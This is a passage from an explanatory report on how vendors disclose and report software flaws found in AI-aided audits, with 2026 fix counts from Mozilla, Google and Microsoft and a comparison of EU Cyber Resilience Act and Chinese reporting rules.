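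Flaws in software that was never publicly available should not get identifiers. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which issues identifiers for software written in Erlang-family languages, likewise requires that the flaw be in a released product, not only in a development branch.

The rules also recommend a separate identifier for each flaw that a vendor can fix independently. Mozilla doesn't do this for bugs it finds itself. In Firefox 150 it grouped 316 of them under three identifiers, one of which covers 154 bugs. This makes no difference to ordinary users, who get all 316 fixes by installing Firefox 150, but it is less convenient for people who maintain an older or modified version of Firefox and have to pick out individual fixes. Mozilla says some other browser makers give no identifier at all to bugs they find themselves.

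### How many of their own flaws vendors fixed in 2026

The broadest measure comes from the November 2026 survey by Lbath and colleagues. CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose by a factor of 2.8 between the first ten months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. From 2019 to 2025, annual growth never exceeded a factor of 1.3. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose by a factor of only 1.6, although they had been growing faster than the vendors' records since 2022.

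The researchers infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far, since they had access to the source all along. That is plausible, but the figure is based on who issued each record, who may not be the person who found the flaw. When an outsider reports a bug in Chrome, Google issues the record, so the figure can overstate how many flaws owners find. Practices like Mozilla's understate it, because hundreds of repairs may appear as three records.

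The vendors' own figures help with both problems:

| Vendor | Earlier rate | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, Firefox | 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 | 423 in April |
| Google, Chrome | Fewer than 1,072 in 23 major releases combined | 1,072 in the next two, Chrome 149 and 150 |
| Microsoft, all products | The combined total for 2024 and 2025 | A higher total by September |

Mozilla gives the clearest breakdown of how its bugs were found. Outsiders reported 41 of April's 423 bugs, so Mozilla's own work accounts for about 90%. Mythos Preview found the 271 that Mozilla announced for Firefox 150. The remaining 111 are split roughly equally among bugs Mythos found that were fixed in other releases, bugs found by other models, and bugs found by older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of unusual input to make it crash. More than 100 people contributed code to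 the effort.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It bases these ratings on symptoms, such as certain memory errors, and generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether a bug can be used in an attack. Some of the 180 may therefore be impossible to exploit in practice, and an attacker would usually need to combine several bugs to take over the browser. Mozilla prefers to spend its time finding and fixing more bugs, which is sensible when its own engineers can make the repair.

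Chrome's total comes to an average of 536 fixes per major release, more than eleven times the earlier average. In August, Google (2026) listed another 327 security fixes in the first stable version of Chrome 152. One fixed a critical flaw that Google itself had reported on 25 May, and another fixed a critical flaw that an outsider had reported in March. Even a well-staffed owner can take months to fix a serious flaw, and when the owner is also the finder, no outsider is tracking how long the fix takes.

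Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Microsoft's monthly release for July fixed at least 570 flaws, almost triple June's record, and that the company attributed the growth to AI-aided discovery. The Stack counted more than 630 flaws in July and nearly 1,000 in September. Microsoft (2026) said in May that its own staff had found a larger share of that month's flaws than before, many of them with AI, and that all went through the same validation and disclosure process as outside reports. Microsoft didn't give the share, so its totals are weaker evidence about internal audits than Mozilla's.

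Together, the figures leave little doubt that large vendors now find and repair their own flaws many times faster than in 2025. They don't show how many flaws remain, which is why Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for scanning one's own code as moderate. All three vendors also have large paid teams, so a company with four developers shouldn't expect the same results.

### When the flaw is in someone else's component

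An audit of proprietary code often reaches code that the owner didn't write. Chrome has more than 2,300 third-party dependencies, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. If the audit finds the memory error in the shop's photo library, the shop should do more than repair its own copy.

An owner whose audit finds an error in a library should first check that the error is in the library's current original version, and not in something the owner's own developers changed. The owner should then tell the library's maintainers privately and include a small test case and a proposed fix, since many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

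The CVE rules cover some of what owners owe others. When a vendor that issues CVE identifiers learns of a flaw in a component it uses, and the component's supplier can issue them too, the vendor must notify the supplier and let it assign the identifier first. If the supplier can't issue identifiers, the vendor should still make a good-faith effort to notify it. Every product that shares the flawed code uses the same identifier, so a customer can see that a shop system and a photo editor need the same repair.

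The harder problem is timing. The first company to ship a fix may reveal the flaw while other users of the library have nothing to install. How much a fix reveals depends on where the company makes it:

- On its own servers, the shop can usually repair the library immediately, because outsiders can't see the code.
- In a closed-source product, the update contains the changed code in compiled form. The vendor should normally agree on a release date with the maintainers.
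- In a public repository, the fix is visible as soon as a developer adds it. Fixes in Chrome's public code typically take weeks to reach most users, a delay that Google calls the patch gap. It is testing two security releases a week to shorten it.

A vague description of the change helps only a little. Google also keeps a bug's details restricted until other projects that depend on the same library have fixed it, but anyone can still read the code of Chrome's fix.

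If attackers are already using the flaw, the owner should ship the fix to its customers without waiting for a common release date. It should send the fix to the maintainers at the same time, or earlier if it can.

Large companies can also pay for some of the work they create. Google and others gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, which helps maintainers handle security reports. Google also helped found Akrites, a project meant to act as a clearinghouse for reports and provide a response team.

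### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns some of these norms into law for hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers a product's online functions if the product can't work properly without them, but it doesn't cover a website like the shop's, which isn't part of any product.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, and severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives these deadlines:

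| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the full notification |

The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to the national incident-response team of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment and, except in special circumstances, to ENISA at the same time. That team passes it on to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available, but may delay this for good security reasons. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

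Finding a flaw through an AI audit doesn't trigger the reporting deadline. According to the law firm Freshfields, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Sandboxed proofs of concept and authorised penetration tests don't qualify. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, explains that a manufacturer becomes aware of exploitation once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that attacks are happening.

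This makes it important to check for attacks after an audit. If Mozilla had been subject to these rules in April, it would have had to report the 271 flaws it found only if there was evidence of attacks. But a vendor that finds a flaw and sees in its records that someone has been using it against customers has 24 hours to send the first warning. A weakness of the rule is that it gives a careless vendor some reason not to check, though the vendor would then also miss attacks on its own customers.

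The Commission published final guidance in July. Addleshaw Goddard, also a law firm, highlights several points that matter to owners of old code:

- The reporting duty continues after support for a product ends.
- Manufacturers don't have to report exploitation they already knew about before 11 September 2026. If they knew only of the flaw, and learn of attacks on it later, they do.
- A manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw in a third-party component only if the flaw is actually exploitable in its product.

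The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, as Steptoe notes, and will matter more for ordinary audit findings. Article 13 requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must also share the code or documentation with them.

Annex I of the Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay, in proportion to the risk. Once an update is available, they must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and impact, the affected products and what users should do. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update.

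This will largely end manufacturers' choice between staying silent and publishing an advisory for products on the EU market. The Act allows the browser makers' compromise, but VMware's reasoning in the vCenter case would not be a valid defence, because the Act doesn't exempt flaws that the manufacturer found itself. These duties last only for a product's support period, so the law will be weakest for old software that customers still run.

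The Act may also discourage some repairs if each one brings new paperwork. A vendor that ships 500 fixes in a release can't reassess the whole product for each one. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, raised this concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the final guidance makes routine security fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate burdens.

Recent changes to EU digital law have not changed the reporting deadlines. An amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, one of its provisions has aligned the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act since 2 August. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would create a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Taylor Wessing. It would mainly change where companies send their reports.

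### China's two-day rule

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, require reporting much earlier. A company in China that provides hardware or software has two days to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whether or not anyone is attacking it. An internal AI audit that finds a flaw therefore creates a reporting duty in China but not in the EU.

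| | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Awareness of attacks, or of a severe incident | Awareness of the flaw |
| First report | Within 24 hours | Within two days |
| Recipient | National response team and ENISA | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Flaw in a component | Tell its maker and share any fix, from December 2027 | Tell its maker immediately |

The difference grows with the number of flaws an audit finds. If a Chinese browser maker had found Mozilla's 271 bugs in one audit, it would have had to send the ministry details of all of them within two days, long before it could repair them. The ministry could use the reports to warn operators of important systems, but they would also help the state's own hackers and anyone who stole them. The EU's platform also holds reports of unrepaired flaws, but attackers already know about most of those flaws.

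Chinese rules also limit whom a finder may tell. In general, nobody may publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, or give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's provider. A Chinese company could therefore report the error in the photo library to its foreign maintainers, but could not warn other foreign companies that use the library.

These duties conflicted in 2021 over Log4j, a logging library that a vast number of programs use. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a critical flaw in it to the maintainers, as disclosure norms recommend. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

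The restrictions apply to people and companies in China. Mosk points out that researchers elsewhere can still publish a flaw in a Chinese product through an independent issuer of CVE records, without the vendor's cooperation. But they can publish only the flaws they find themselves, so foreign customers may never hear about those the vendor finds in its own AI audit unless it issues an advisory.
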